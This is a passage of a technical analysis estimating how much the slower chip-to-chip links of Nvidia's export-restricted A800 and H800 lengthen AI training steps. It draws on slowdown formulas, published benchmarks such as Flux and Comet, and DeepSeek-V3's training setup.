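For one sequence of 2,048 tokens, each chip sends 352 megabytes per layer and performs 2.78 trillion operations. The table gives the resulting times in milliseconds, using one-way NVLink speeds and assuming that chips don't compute while they send data.

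| Chip | Calculation | Transfers | Total | Transfers as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 17.8 | 1.17 | 19.0 | 6.2% |
| A800 | 17.8 | 1.76 | 19.6 | 9.0% |
| H100 | 5.6 | 0.78 | 6.4 | 12.2% |
| H800 | 5.6 | 1.76 | 7.4 | 23.8% |

The values of f are the flagships' shares, 0.062 for the A100 and 0.122 for the H100. For the A800, the slowdown formula gives 1 + 0.062 × 0.5 = 1.03, so a step takes about 3 per cent longer than on an A100. For the H800, it gives 1 + 0.122 × 1.25 = 1.15, so a step takes about 15 per cent longer than on an H100. The H800 therefore does about 13 per cent less training per hour, which is the figure that matters for cost-effectiveness.

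The A800 and H800 both have 400 GB/s of NVLink and spend 1.76 milliseconds on transfers. But the H800 finishes its calculation in less than a third of the A800's time, so transfers take up a much larger share of its step.

Even before Nvidia cut any links, the H100 was more sensitive to link speed than the A100. It calculates 3.2 times as fast, but its NVLink is only 1.5 times as fast, so f doubles from 6 to 12 per cent. If Nvidia had cut the H100's links by a third, as it did the A100's, they would have run at 600 GB/s and training would have slowed by 6 per cent, twice the A800's slowdown. The deeper cut to 400 GB/s raises the slowdown to 15 per cent. Holding links at a fixed speed would slow training even more on a faster chip, such as one from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation.

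Overlapping transfers with calculation could in principle remove the whole loss here too. The H800's transfers take 31 per cent as long as its calculation, so engineers would have to find enough calculation to fill that time without depending on the data being sent, for example by alternating between two batches.

### Changing the assumptions

The results are sensitive to the model's width and the number of chips that share a layer. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others, again with no overlap.

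| Change | Extra time, A800 against A100 | Extra time, H800 against H100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 15% |
| Width of 16,384 | 2% | 12% |
| Width of 8,192 | 4% | 22% |
| Width of 4,096 | 8% | 37% |
| Four chips share each layer | 1% | 7% |
| Calculation at 70% of peak | 4% | 20% |
| Links at 80% of nominal speed | 4% | 19% |
| Chips recompute activations | 3% | 17% |
| Switches do the adding | not available | 9% |
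| No tensor parallelism | about 0% | about 0% |

Few engineers would split each layer of a model with a width of 4,096 across eight chips, the arrangement for which the estimated loss is 37 per cent. That width is typical of a model with about 7 billion parameters, and the data structures needed to train it take up 112 GB, which fits on two 80 GB chips. The ratio of traffic to arithmetic is proportional to one less than the number of chips sharing a layer, so going from eight chips to two divides it by seven. The H800's loss then falls to 7 per cent. Large models do need eight chips, but they are also wider. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, for which the estimated loss is 12 per cent.

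Slower links cause a larger loss when the chips calculate faster. Well-tuned software may run the chips at more than half of peak, and at 70 per cent the H800's loss rises to 20 per cent. If the chips use 8-bit numbers to calculate twice as fast but still exchange 16-bit activations, the loss is 27 per cent.

Real links also run below their nominal speed. The table assumes that both chips reach 80 per cent of it, because DeepSeek achieved 160 of a nominal 200 GB/s on the H800. It would be unfair to compare the H800's achieved speed with the H100's nominal speed, which would give a loss of 22 per cent. Li and colleagues measured a higher speed, up to 188 GB/s, in all-reduces over four chips on a server with the same nominal NVLink speed as the H800. At that speed, the H800's loss would be about 16 per cent.

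They also found that a direct transfer between two chips needed about 128 megabytes of data to reach full speed, while each all-reduce in the worked example handles only 50. Small transfers are slower because each one has a fixed start-up delay. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), a simulator of AI inference, adds such a delay to the ring formula used here and finds that the result closely fits measurements of Nvidia's communication software. Turning off some NVLink connections presumably doesn't change the delay, so the delay adds about the same time on the H100 and the H800 and makes the percentage gap between them a little smaller.

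Recomputation saves memory by discarding most activations during the forward pass and calculating them again during the backward pass. Li and colleagues count six all-reduces per layer with recomputation instead of four, and eight operations per parameter instead of six. Because traffic grows more than arithmetic, the H800's loss rises from 15 to 17 per cent.

Switches that do arithmetic help the H800 most. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in-network computing for operations, such as additions, that run inside the network's hardware. Nvidia's NVLink switches gained this ability with the H100 generation. Ideally, each chip sends its partial results to the switch once and gets the total back, which takes 2bsh bytes in each direction instead of the ring's 3.5bsh. That would reduce the H800's loss to about 9 per cent if its servers have the same switches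 as the H100's, though real transfers would save somewhat less.

A mistake with units can change the result as much as any of these choices. Lamy-Poirier derives almost the same ratio of arithmetic to traffic, allowing for recomputation. But he appears to divide the bytes that a chip sends in one direction by the A100's two-way NVLink speed of 600 GB/s, which would halve the estimated delay. The same mistake in the calculation above would lower the H800's figure from 15 per cent to 8 per cent.

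### Checking the method against measured runs

Li and colleagues built a very similar model of training time. It adds up the time for calculation, for each kind of transfer and for idle periods in the pipeline, and it treats tensor-parallel transfers as this section does, including recomputation. They compared its estimates with real training for eight combinations of model and layout, with between 1.5 and 145 billion parameters, and report that the estimates were about 95 per cent accurate.

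The fastest machines in the paper were almost certainly H800 servers. The paper calls the chips only "Hopper", Nvidia's name for the H100's generation, but it lists 989 trillion operations per second and 400 GB/s of NVLink. The largest model tested had a width of 12,288, with each layer split across eight chips, as in the worked example. Across all runs, tensor-parallel transfers took 10 to 45 per cent of the step. The 24 per cent calculated above for the H800 falls inside that range, which also covers runs on older hardware with slower links.

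A model of training time by Wu and colleagues at IEIT Systems, a Chinese server maker, gives a second check. It predicts 44.3 seconds per step for Yuan 1.0, an earlier language model that the company trained on 2,128 GPUs. The measured average was 46.2 seconds, so the prediction was 4 per cent too low. The timing model puts tensor-parallel transfers at 5.9 per cent of the step, close to the 6.2 per cent calculated here for the A100. If f is 5.9 per cent, cutting the link speed by a third would lengthen the step by 3 per cent.

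They then used the model to predict how slower links would affect the training of Yuan 2.0, which has 103 billion parameters and a width of 8,192. The table shows the predicted step time on 96 chips for two ways of splitting the work.

| Chip-to-chip speed | With tensor parallelism | Without tensor parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| 400 GB/s | 269.6 s | 246.0 s |
| 200 GB/s | 303.0 s | 246.1 s |
| 100 GB/s | 369.9 s | 246.2 s |

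With tensor parallelism, halving the link speed adds 33 seconds, or 12 per cent, and halving it again adds another 67 seconds. The slowdown formula gives the same results with f = 12.4 per cent because Wu and colleagues' model also assumes that these transfers never overlap with calculation. The table is therefore not independent evidence for that assumption.

Xu, Su and colleagues instead calculate the link speed a model needs. For Llama 3.1 405B, with eight chips sharing each layer and processing 8,192 tokens at a time, each chip sends 470 megabytes per all-reduce, which matches the ring formula above. Finishing in one to two milliseconds would take a one-way speed of 235 to 470 GB/s. The H100's 450 GB/s is near the top of that range. The H800's 200 GB/s is below it, so its all-reduce would take 2.35 milliseconds. The time limit is only an illustration, so missing it doesn't make the H800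 unusable.

These comparisons show that simple formulas can predict the length of a training step to within about 5 per cent on a given machine. None of them covers the same model on two chips that differ only in link speed. The estimated loss on the A800 is smaller than a 5 per cent error, so calculation alone cannot establish that loss precisely. The estimates for the H800 mostly fall between 7 and 22 per cent, so calculation is accurate enough to show that the loss would be noticeable if engineers kept the same layout.

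### What engineers do when they know the link is slow

Engineers who know their links are slow can choose a different layout. Li and colleagues tested this on their Hopper servers with a model of 39 billion parameters. The usual advice for eight-chip servers is to have all eight chips share each layer, which here meant a two-stage pipeline. The team's software instead recommended having four chips share each layer and using a four-stage pipeline, which made training 17 per cent faster on the same number of chips.

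The formulas in this section predict a gain of 18 per cent when recomputation and Li and colleagues' expression for pipeline idle time are added. The close match is partly luck, because the assumed speed, half of peak, is only approximate. The same formulas predict that a step takes 24 per cent longer on the H800 than on the H100 if eight chips share each layer on both machines. If four chips share each layer on both, which is the better choice for either machine, the difference falls to 11 per cent, so changing the layout removes more than half of the loss.

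Wu and colleagues trained Yuan 2.0 without any tensor parallelism. They had calculated that with tensor parallelism, Yuan 2.0 would need links of 730 GB/s to run as efficiently as Yuan 1.0, well above the H800's 400 GB/s. Without it, according to their table, cutting the link speed to a quarter makes almost no difference. When they benchmarked this layout on a cluster, the predicted step time was within 1.5 per cent of the measured one.

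Giving up tensor parallelism normally creates a memory problem, because the first chips in a long pipeline have to store activations for many batches at once. Wu and colleagues solved it by giving those chips fewer layers. In an example with 24 layers and eight stages, this reduced the peak memory on a chip from 78 GB to 56 GB. They predict that the new layout would also be faster at every link speed, including the highest. A company with H100s could therefore use it too, and the H800's disadvantage for that model would almost disappear.

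Other methods change the model itself. *Tensor-Parallelism with Partially Synchronized Activations* (2025) proposes that chips exchange only part of their activations at each all-reduce, which reduces traffic in proportion. If chips exchanged half of them, the H800's estimated loss would fall from 15 to 8 per cent, but developers would have to check that the model learns as well as before.

A formula can compare known layouts, but it cannot predict which new ones a team will invent, how well its software will run them, or how much engineering time they will take. These factors can matter more than link speed. Narayanan and colleagues found that a poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve training speed even on A100s with full-speed links, a far larger loss than any estimated here for the A800 or H800.

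## Controlled tests of slower links

A direct test of the A800's slower links would be to run the same training job on A100s and A800s with the same software and compare the times. The first figures in the press for the A800 and H800 did not come from such tests. Better evidence comes from engineers who ran AI models on machines with different links for other reasons, usually to show what new software could do.

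### The early figures

*NVIDIA A800 China-Tailored GPU Performance within 70% of A100* (TechPowerUp, May 2023) credited the 70% figure to MyDrivers, a Chinese technology site. The article did not specify the model, software or number of chips. TechPowerUp then multiplied the A100's computing speeds by 0.7, which it called "napkin math", and wrongly arrived at 437 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the A800. The correct figure for both chips is 624 trillion, counted the same way, which includes operations skipped because they involve zeros.

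The 70 per cent figure probably came from the NVLink cut, which left the A800 with 67 per cent of the A100's bandwidth, rather than from a training test. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* also reported the cut. A chip at 70 per cent of the A100's speed takes 43 per cent longer over each training step. By the slowdown formula, the A800 would be that slow only if NVLink transfers took up 86 per cent of the A100's step time. *FLUX* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2024) reports a share of 8 to 11 per cent when training two large models.

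The best-known figure for the H800 comes from a Reuters story of 3 May 2023, reprinted in The Financial Express as *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* (2023). According to the story, industry experts expected the H800 to take 10 to 30 per cent longer on some AI tasks and thought it could double some costs. A longer version in Taipei Times (2023) shows who made each estimate.

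Naveen Rao forecast the 10 to 30 per cent slowdown before Nvidia had begun shipping the H800 in high volumes. He was chief executive of MosaicML, a start-up that helped customers run AI models on limited hardware. Rao spoke of a "system slowdown", which Reuters took to mean extra time. If he meant lost speed instead, tasks would take 11 to 43 per cent longer. The 15 per cent calculated for the H800 falls inside both ranges. Rao also expected engineers to get around the slower links with better algorithms.

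The doubled cost came from an anonymous industry source, who said that if a chip took twice as long to finish a job, training would cost $20 million instead of $10 million. The source thought Alibaba or Baidu could easily afford that. The figures were an illustration, not a measurement of the H800. The H800 would take twice as long as the H100 only if NVLink transfers took up 80 per cent of each training step on the H100.

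Reuters also reported an estimate by Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, that H800 systems would cut the training time of its largest AI model from 11 days to four, making them 2.75 times as fast as its older systems. The calculation in the previous section gives a similar ratio of 2.6 between the H800 and the A800, but the match may be a coincidence, because Reuters didn't name the older chips or say how many chips each system had. Tencent's estimate shows why Chinese companies wanted the H800, but it doesn't measure the loss from slower links, which would need a comparison with the H100.

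### The same models on three kinds of link

Chang and colleagues at Peking University and ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 2 70B on three clusters of 128 GPUs each. One cluster had A100 cards that communicated inside each server over PCIe, another had A100 modules with NVLink, and the third had H800 modules. Every run used the same layout, with eight chips sharing each layer, eight pipeline stages and two copies of the model.

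The two A100 clusters come close to a controlled test of link speed. With NVLink, the A100s spent 8 to 11 per cent of training time on tensor-parallel transfers that did not overlap with calculation. With PCIe, the share was 40 to 75 per cent, though that range also covers prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. PCIe carries 64 GB/s here, so a transfer should take about 9.4 times as long as over NVLink. The slowdown formula, applied to the NVLink share, gives 45 to 54 per cent for PCIe, within the measured range.

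The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of slower chip-to-chip links. A100 cards also calculate more slowly than A100 modules, and the servers with cards had slower connections to one another, with two 100-gigabit network cards each, compared with four 200-gigabit ones in the servers with modules.

These measurements also give the best available estimate for the A800. If transfers take 8 to 11 per cent of each training step on the A100, making them 50 per cent longer adds 4 to 5.5 per cent to the training time. The formulas in the previous section gave 3 per cent for a model as wide as GPT-3 and 4 per cent for one as wide as Llama 2 70B.

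### Hiding tensor-parallel transfers

Chang and colleagues ran these tests to evaluate Flux, a program that overlaps tensor-parallel transfers with the calculations that depend on them. Earlier programs split each matrix multiplication into about as many pieces as there were chips, so that a chip could send one finished piece while it worked on the next. But GPUs work inefficiently on small pieces, which could lose more time than the overlap saved.

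A GPU already divides a large multiplication into small blocks, called tiles, which it works on in parallel. Flux keeps the multiplication as one program and adds the communication to each tile. The GPU can send each finished tile straight to the chip that needs it. When a tile needs data from another chip, the GPU works on other tiles until the data arrives.

Chang and colleagues measured overlap efficiency, the share of communication time that each method removed. Perfect overlap scores 100 per cent, and a negative score means the method ran more slowly than no overlap. The table compares Flux with TransformerEngine, Nvidia's own software. The last column gives Flux's largest gain in training speed over Megatron-LM, a standard training program, run without overlap.

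| Cluster | Average overlap efficiency, TransformerEngine | Average overlap efficiency, Flux | Largest training gain from Flux |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, PCIe | −67% | 40% | 24% |
| A100, NVLink | −61% | 63% | 5% |
| H800, NVLink | 20% | 72% | 10% |

Flux helped the H800 twice as much as the A100 with NVLink. Chang and colleagues explain that the H800 computes faster, so communication takes up a larger share of its time.

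The gain on the H800 gives a rough measure of how much its slower links delay training. Training 10 per cent faster cuts the time per step by 9 per cent. If that saving was 72 per cent of the time spent on exposed transfers, those transfers had taken up about 13 per cent of each step. The same calculation gives 6 to 8 per cent for the A100 with NVLink, where the measured share was 8 to 11 per cent. It therefore seems to underestimate the share by about a quarter, and the H800's true share may have been nearer 17 per cent. The H100's NVLink would have finished the same transfers 2.25 times as fast, so on these figures the H800 took 8 to 10 per cent longer per step than an H100 would have.

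That is less than the 15 per cent calculated for GPT-3's width. The calculation assumed that the H800s ran at half their peak speed. They may have run slower, which would make the transfers a smaller part of the step. Flux may also have hidden less communication in full training runs than in the separate operations used to measure its efficiency.

In inference on eight H800s, prefill was up to 66 per cent faster with Flux than with vLLM, a widely used inference program. Flux did not speed up decoding, the stage in which the model generates its answer one token at a time, because the matrices are small and leave the GPU few other tiles to work on while it waits.

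The H800's slower links may not slow decoding much. With 64 users at once, chips running a model as wide as GPT-3 combine only about 1.6 megabytes in each exchange, far less than a transfer needs to reach full speed. Most of the exchange time is therefore probably the fixed start-up delay, which should be about the same on the H100.

These results describe 2024 software and are useful mainly for showing what H800 owners could do while the chip was still fairly new.

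### Mixture-of-experts models on H800s

The largest losses appear in mixture-of-experts models. *Comet* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), another ByteDance project, reports that communication took an average of 47 per cent of the forward pass when several such models ran on eight H800s with Megatron-LM. Eight H800s fit in one server, so this traffic would have used NVLink.

If H100s had done the same work with transfers 2.25 times as fast, the transfers would have taken 21 units of time instead of 47, while calculation would still have taken 53. The total would have fallen from 100 to 74, so the H800 takes 35 per cent longer. This is probably an overestimate, because start-up delays and time spent waiting for slower chips would not shrink in proportion to the increase in bandwidth. The estimate also covers only the forward pass.

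Zhang and colleagues then removed most of the waiting with a system called Comet. A chip usually multiplies tokens in tiles of, for example, 128, and the tokens for one tile may come from several other chips. Waiting for every token to arrive before starting wastes time. Comet sorts the tokens by the chip they come from and starts with those already in local memory while the rest are in transit. In the second half of each expert's work, it calculates the results a few columns at a time across all the experts, so the chip can start sending finished columns before the calculation ends. It also adjusts how many of the chip's calculating units handle communication, since the best number depends on the model and the hardware.

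Comet sped up a single mixture-of-experts layer by an average of 1.96 times and whole models by 1.71 times, compared with the best existing systems. The tests used Mixtral-8x7B, Qwen2-MoE and Phi3.5-MoE on clusters of H800s and of L20s, a slower Nvidia chip.

If Comet's average speedup of 1.71 times applied to the H800 runs that spent 47 per cent of their time on communication, their total time would fall from 100 units to 58.5. An H100 would need at least 53 units for calculation, even if it overlapped every transfer with calculation, so the H800 would take at most about 10 per cent longer. ByteDance has used Comet in clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, and Zhang and colleagues report that it saved millions of GPU-hours.

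### DeepSeek's cheaper A100 servers

In 2021, before the export rule, DeepSeek's engineers chose slower links to save money when designing a cluster of 10,000 A100s. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) compares the resulting servers with Nvidia's DGX A100. Both servers hold eight A100s with 40 GB of memory each. In the DGX, NVLink connects all eight chips, and nine 200-gigabit InfiniBand cards connect the server to the network. DeepSeek's server used PCIe A100 cards, one InfiniBand card and, at first, no NVLink. DeepSeek later added NVLink bridges between pairs of A100s to train large language models.

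| | DeepSeek's design | DGX A100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit matrix multiplication, trillion operations per second per chip | 220 | 263 |
| Relative price of one server | 60% | 100% |
| Power per server | 2,500 W | 4,200 W |
| Relative price of all servers | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Relative price of the network | 350 | 4,000 |
| Relative price of the cluster | 11,600 | 23,000 |

An and colleagues conclude that their cluster achieved 80 per cent of the DGX's performance at half the cost. That would be about 1.6 times as much computing per dollar. Almost a third of the saving came from the network, which needed 122 switches instead of 1,320.

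However, the 80 per cent figure is weak evidence about links. The benchmark behind it multiplies matrices on a single chip, which doesn't use links, and the gap of about 17 per cent comes from the difference between A100 cards and modules. An and colleagues say that they "generally" reached 80 per cent but don't report training the same model on both designs. The saving also doesn't apply to the A800. DeepSeek saved money by leaving out expensive switches and network cards, but the buyer of an eight-module A800 server still pays for the equipment that connects the modules.

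DeepSeek's training results are more informative. It trained LLaMA-13B using a four-stage pipeline, and a training step took 64.1 seconds on 64 GPUs and 9.7 seconds on 512. If the stated batch size of 4,096 counts sequences, those times imply an MFU of about 51 per cent on 64 GPUs and 42 per cent on 512. Narayanan and colleagues reached 52 per cent with much faster links, though for a far larger model. A team that arranges its work to suit slow links can therefore keep its chips busy.

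DeepSeek assigned the eight GPUs in each server to eight different copies of the model, so that they would send their pipeline results at different times and not compete for the server's single InfiniBand card. It also wrote a program for averaging gradients, HFReduce, which adds them up on the server's main processors and leaves the GPUs free to calculate. In tests on 16 to 1,440 GPUs, HFReduce moved 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s between servers, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s for Nvidia's standard communication software. Training an image-recognition model took about half as long with HFReduce as with Nvidia's software.

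### Adding chips without changing the links

Many papers report scaling tests, which measure how much training speeds up as engineers add chips. These tests keep the links the same, so they don't show the effect of link speed. For LLaMA-13B, An and colleagues report a parallel efficiency of 91 per cent, meaning that eight times as many GPUs gave 91 per cent of an eightfold speed-up. But their step times give a speed-up of only 6.6 times, or 82 per cent of eightfold.

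They also trained DeepSeekMoE-16B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its efficiency, relative to 40 GPUs, was 93 per cent on 320 GPUs and 76 per cent on 640. Part of the loss is unrelated to links, because the total batch stayed the same, so each pipeline had fewer sequences to process and spent a larger share of its time filling and emptying. For ten stages and one sequence at a time, Li and colleagues' formula puts pipeline idle time at less than 1 per cent on 40 GPUs, 6 per cent on 320 and 11 per cent on 640. That would explain most of the loss on 320 GPUs and a little under half of it on 640.

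Li and colleagues' results partly support treating calculation and communication separately. They kept the amount of work per chip constant and found that chips calculated at about the same fraction of peak speed whether training used one chip or up to 64. They also obtained records of five production models trained on 384 to 1,664 GPUs. Communication took up to 20, 27, 43, 53 and 55 per cent of the models' training time. They don't identify the models or say how much of the traffic crossed NVLink. The H800's links between servers are as fast as the H100's, so a high communication share alone does not mean a job would run much more slowly on the H800.

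### Training on Frontier

Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, shows how much the slowdown from slow links can depend on software. Each server has four AMD MI250X accelerators, and each accelerator consists of two chips that software treats as separate GPUs. Those two chips exchange data at 200 GB/s, but the links between accelerators run at only 50 or 100 GB/s. The network between servers has half the bandwidth of a DGX A100's.

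Xu and colleagues trained a model with 20 billion parameters on 384 of these chips. They started with the fullest form of ZeRO, in which the chips must collect the divided parameters again for every layer. They then used an improved version, ZeRO++, which compresses data before sending it and keeps an extra copy of the parameters in each server. This raised training speed by 40 per cent.

Their own method divides the data to suit the machine's layout. It splits the parameters only between the two chips of one accelerator, so the most frequent traffic uses the fastest link. It splits the gradients among the eight chips of a server, and spreads the optimizer's records, which chips exchange least often, over the whole cluster. The method was 71 per cent faster than ZeRO++ and 2.4 times as fast as the original method. Testing only the original could have led an engineer to blame the links for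 a loss that better software could recover.

The method uses more memory per chip, which limits it to models of up to about 36 billion parameters. It also rounds parameters to 8 bits and gradients to 4 bits before sending them, but in tests on up to 14 billion tokens, the model learned about as well as with the original method. Xu and colleagues compared programs on one machine, so we can't tell from their results how much faster Frontier would have been with better links.

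### Simulating chips under the export rules

Simulation can vary one feature of a chip while holding the rest fixed, which is hard to do with real hardware. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, searched for chip designs that would comply with the US limits on computing speed, link bandwidth and performance density. They simulated inference, not training. Their best designs were 4 per cent faster at prefill and 27 per cent faster at decoding than a "restricted device baseline", apparently a chip that the rules cover.

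Decoding probably gained more because it depends mainly on memory bandwidth, which these rules don't limit. Designers who aren't allowed to add computing speed can still add faster memory. Ning and Wentzlaff also found that computing speed alone predicts a chip's performance poorly. Combining it with other design features made the range of performance among chips with similar scores up to 42 times narrower.

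Later simulators model the links in more detail. *C2C-Explorer* (2026), which simulates chip-to-chip links within and between groups of chips, reports an error of less than 9 per cent. With an error near that limit, a simulator could detect a 35 per cent loss on the H800, but any likely loss on the A800 would be smaller than the error.

### Why the estimates differ

The table compares the calculated losses with those inferred from the tests. Each figure is how much longer the export variant takes than its flagship.

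| Chip and workload | Extra time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A800, model as wide as GPT-3 | 3% | Calculation |
| A800, GPT-3 and Llama 2 70B | 4–5.5% | Transfer times measured on A100s |
| H800, model as wide as GPT-3 | 15% | Calculation |
| H800, GPT-3 or Llama 2 70B | 8–10% | Inferred from Flux's largest gain |
| H800, "some AI tasks" | 10–30% | Rao's forecast |
| H800, mixture-of-experts models without overlap | Up to 35% | Communication share in the forward pass |
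| H800, mixture-of-experts models with Comet | Up to about 10% | Communication share and Comet's average gain |

Much of the variation in the H800's results comes from the workload. GPT-3's wide layers require a lot of arithmetic for each byte sent, while a mixture-of-experts model with small experts requires little.

The time lost to slower links also depends on how the work is split across chips. All of Flux's training runs used tensor parallelism across eight chips. The A800 or H800 would lose less time with a pipeline like the one DeepSeek used for LLaMA-13B.

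Software accounts for the fall from 35 per cent to about 10 in the last two rows. H100 owners can also use Comet, but they have less to gain, because communication without overlap takes 28 per cent of the H100's time in the example, compared with 47 per cent of the H800's. A program that hides most transfers therefore narrows the gap between the two chips. Rao made the 10-to-30-per-cent forecast in 2023, before ByteDance had published either program.

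## Training runs on the H800 in practice

The best-documented H800 training run is DeepSeek-V3's, a model released in December 2024. DeepSeek described the model and its training in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and Zhao and colleagues later explained how the hardware had shaped both. In both accounts, the developer is reporting on its own successful work. They include detailed timings from 2,048 H800s, but no H100 run for comparison.

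### How DeepSeek arranged the work

DeepSeek divided V3's 61 layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. It used no tensor parallelism in training, so each chip stored more of the model and its activations. To make room, DeepSeek recomputed some activations that took little compute instead of storing them, and kept a running average of the parameters in the servers' CPU memory.

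The experts still created heavy traffic between chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, this communication took about as long as the calculation. If the two had run one after the other, the chips would have spent about half of that time waiting. Nvidia similarly estimates in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) that unoptimised expert traffic can take up to 60 per cent of training time in models like V3.

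DeepSeek overlapped most of this traffic with calculation, using a scheduling method called DualPipe. It divides each layer's work into four parts: attention, sending tokens to experts, the experts' calculation, and collecting the results. It then pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another. While the chips calculate attention for one batch, the links carry the other batch's tokens, and then the two swap. DualPipe also feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends, so stages spend less time waiting for work. But each chip has to hold parameters for two stages of the model instead of one.

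Zhao and colleagues timed a full training step at 19.9 seconds. The phase in which forward and backward passes overlap took 14 seconds, or 70 per cent of the step. Pipeline idle time took another 2.1 seconds, about 10 per cent.

DeepSeek also reduced the amount of data by sending tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved the outgoing traffic compared with 16-bit numbers. The results still came back in 16 bits because they needed more precision. The team tried to shrink them too, with a logarithmic number format of its own design. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, an 8-bit version was more accurate than the standard 8-bit formats. But converting numbers into and out of the format could add 50 to 100 per cent overhead to the exchange, so DeepSeek dropped it.

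### Sending each token to at most four servers

DeepSeek made its most unusual adaptation to the model itself. It divided each layer's 256 experts into eight groups of 32 and put one group on each server. Each token uses eight of the experts in a layer.

Zhao and colleagues use t for the time to send one token to another server over InfiniBand. If a token's eight experts are in eight different servers, sending it takes 8t. If several of the experts are in the same server, the token crosses InfiniBand only once to reach them all. A chip in that server receives it and passes copies to the others over NVLink, which is about four times as fast. The InfiniBand time therefore depends on the number of servers, not the number of experts.

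DeepSeek then added node-limited routing, which restricts each token to experts in at most four servers and so caps the InfiniBand time at 4t. A token in 8-bit form takes about 7 kilobytes, so t is about 0.18 microseconds at the 40 GB/s that DeepSeek achieves. For 4,096 tokens on each chip, the cap cuts the sending time from 5.9 milliseconds to at most 2.9.

The saving from 8t to 4t is the difference between the worst cases without and with the rule. If tokens chose their experts at random, the eight experts would be spread across 5.3 servers on average, so forwarding over NVLink alone would cut the average to 5.3t. The four-server rule would cut that by about a quarter. (Like DeepSeek's example, this ignores the possibility that one of the servers is the token's own.) The rule also makes the time more predictable, which matters because one slow exchange can hold up many chips.

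Under node-limited routing, a token whose eight best experts sit in five or more servers is sent to some experts that suit it less well. DeepSeek tested the rule on smaller models before adopting it, but doesn't report how well V3 would have performed without it.

### Which adaptations did slow NVLink require?

Most of DeepSeek's engineering changes deal with the network between servers, which is just as slow on an H100 system, although commentators often credit the engineering as a whole with overcoming the H800's slow chip-to-chip links.

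| Adaptation | What it works around | Use on H100 servers |
|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism | Slow NVLink | Optional |
| DualPipe | Traffic between servers, pipeline idle time | Useful |
| Node-limited routing | A network much slower than NVLink | Useful, since the difference is larger |
| 8-bit tokens | Traffic on all links | Useful |
| Eight 400-gigabit cards | Traffic between servers | Standard equipment |

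Avoiding tensor parallelism is the only change in the table that slow NVLink mainly explains, and the small size of V3's experts was another reason for it. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* recommends keeping each expert whole on one chip, because splitting small matrices further makes the chips calculate less efficiently. Even a team with H100s might therefore have used tensor parallelism only for attention.

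Nvidia's own software supports this view. Megatron Core, its library for training large models, includes DeepEP, the program DeepSeek wrote and released for expert traffic. Nvidia recommends DeepEP for chips with full-speed NVLink.

NVLink even had capacity to spare in V3's training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts NVLink's achieved speed at 160 GB/s, 3.2 times InfiniBand's 50 GB/s. In the time InfiniBand takes to deliver a token to a server, NVLink can pass it on to 3.2 experts. Each V3 token uses eight experts in up to four servers, or about two per server. NVLink therefore needs only about 60 per cent as long as InfiniBand, so a faster NVLink would not have made the exchange finish sooner. DeepSeek says V3 could have used up to 13 experts per token with the same communication overhead.

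Managing this traffic still took up computing capacity, occupying up to 20 of each H800's 132 streaming multiprocessors, or 15 per cent. These moved data between InfiniBand and NVLink, added up results from different experts and converted number formats. To keep them from disturbing the other multiprocessors, the team wrote parts of the program in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips. An H100 running the same program would have to do the same jobs. It might need fewer multiprocessors for them because its NVLink is faster, but DeepSeek had no H100 measurement to report.

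With V3's layout, the direct loss from slower NVLink was probably very small. DeepSeek may have lost more because it could not choose freely between layouts. With fast NVLink, it might have used some tensor parallelism and a shorter pipeline, which would have reduced idle time. But removing all the idle time would have shortened each step by only 10 per cent.

### Throughput, and why the MFU is hard to compare

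The cluster trained on 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 1,540 tokens per second on each chip. Zhao and colleagues convert this into an MFU of 43.7 per cent, or 432 trillion operations per second per chip. They also give a lower figure of 38.9 per cent, or 385 trillion operations. The higher figure includes the full attention calculation, as is traditional in Nvidia's Megatron software. The lower one includes only the half that the model needs, because each token attends only to the tokens before it.

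V3's MFU appears to match that of the best-known training run on H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38 to 43 per cent for Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, trained on up to 16,384 H100s with tensor parallelism across eight chips. This apparent match is not enough to conclude that the H800's slower links had no effect on efficiency.

That comparison makes the H800 look better than it should because the two companies used different number formats. Meta calculated in 16 bits. DeepSeek ran most of V3's large matrix multiplications in 8 bits, which the H800 can do twice as fast, but both companies measured utilization against the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek kept 16 bits or more for attention, the output layer and a few other sensitive parts.

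The gap between DeepSeek's two MFU figures implies that attention made up about 12 per cent of the necessary arithmetic. If 85 per cent of all operations ran in 8 bits, the H800's peak for this mixture would be about 1,720 trillion operations per second, not 989 trillion, and 385 trillion would be 22 per cent of it. This low figure is not necessarily due to slow links, because DeepSeek's 8-bit method required extra steps to preserve accuracy, and these steps did not speed up.

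Other differences favour Llama. It uses all its parameters to process every token, which gives chips large matrices to multiply. Nvidia found that matrix multiplication takes about 70 per cent of the running time for Llama 3 405B but less than 50 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, whose chips spend more time sorting tokens, starting small tasks and on other overhead. But Meta ran four to eight times as many chips at once, and efficiency tends to fall as a cluster grows. Because of these differences, comparing the two MFU figures can't isolate the effect of NVLink.

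*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* offers a closer comparison. In it, Nvidia benchmarked DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 H100s with 8-bit arithmetic and reached 368 trillion operations per second per chip. DeepSeek's H800s were 5 per cent faster if Nvidia's figure includes only the necessary half of the attention operations, and 17 per cent faster if it includes all of them.

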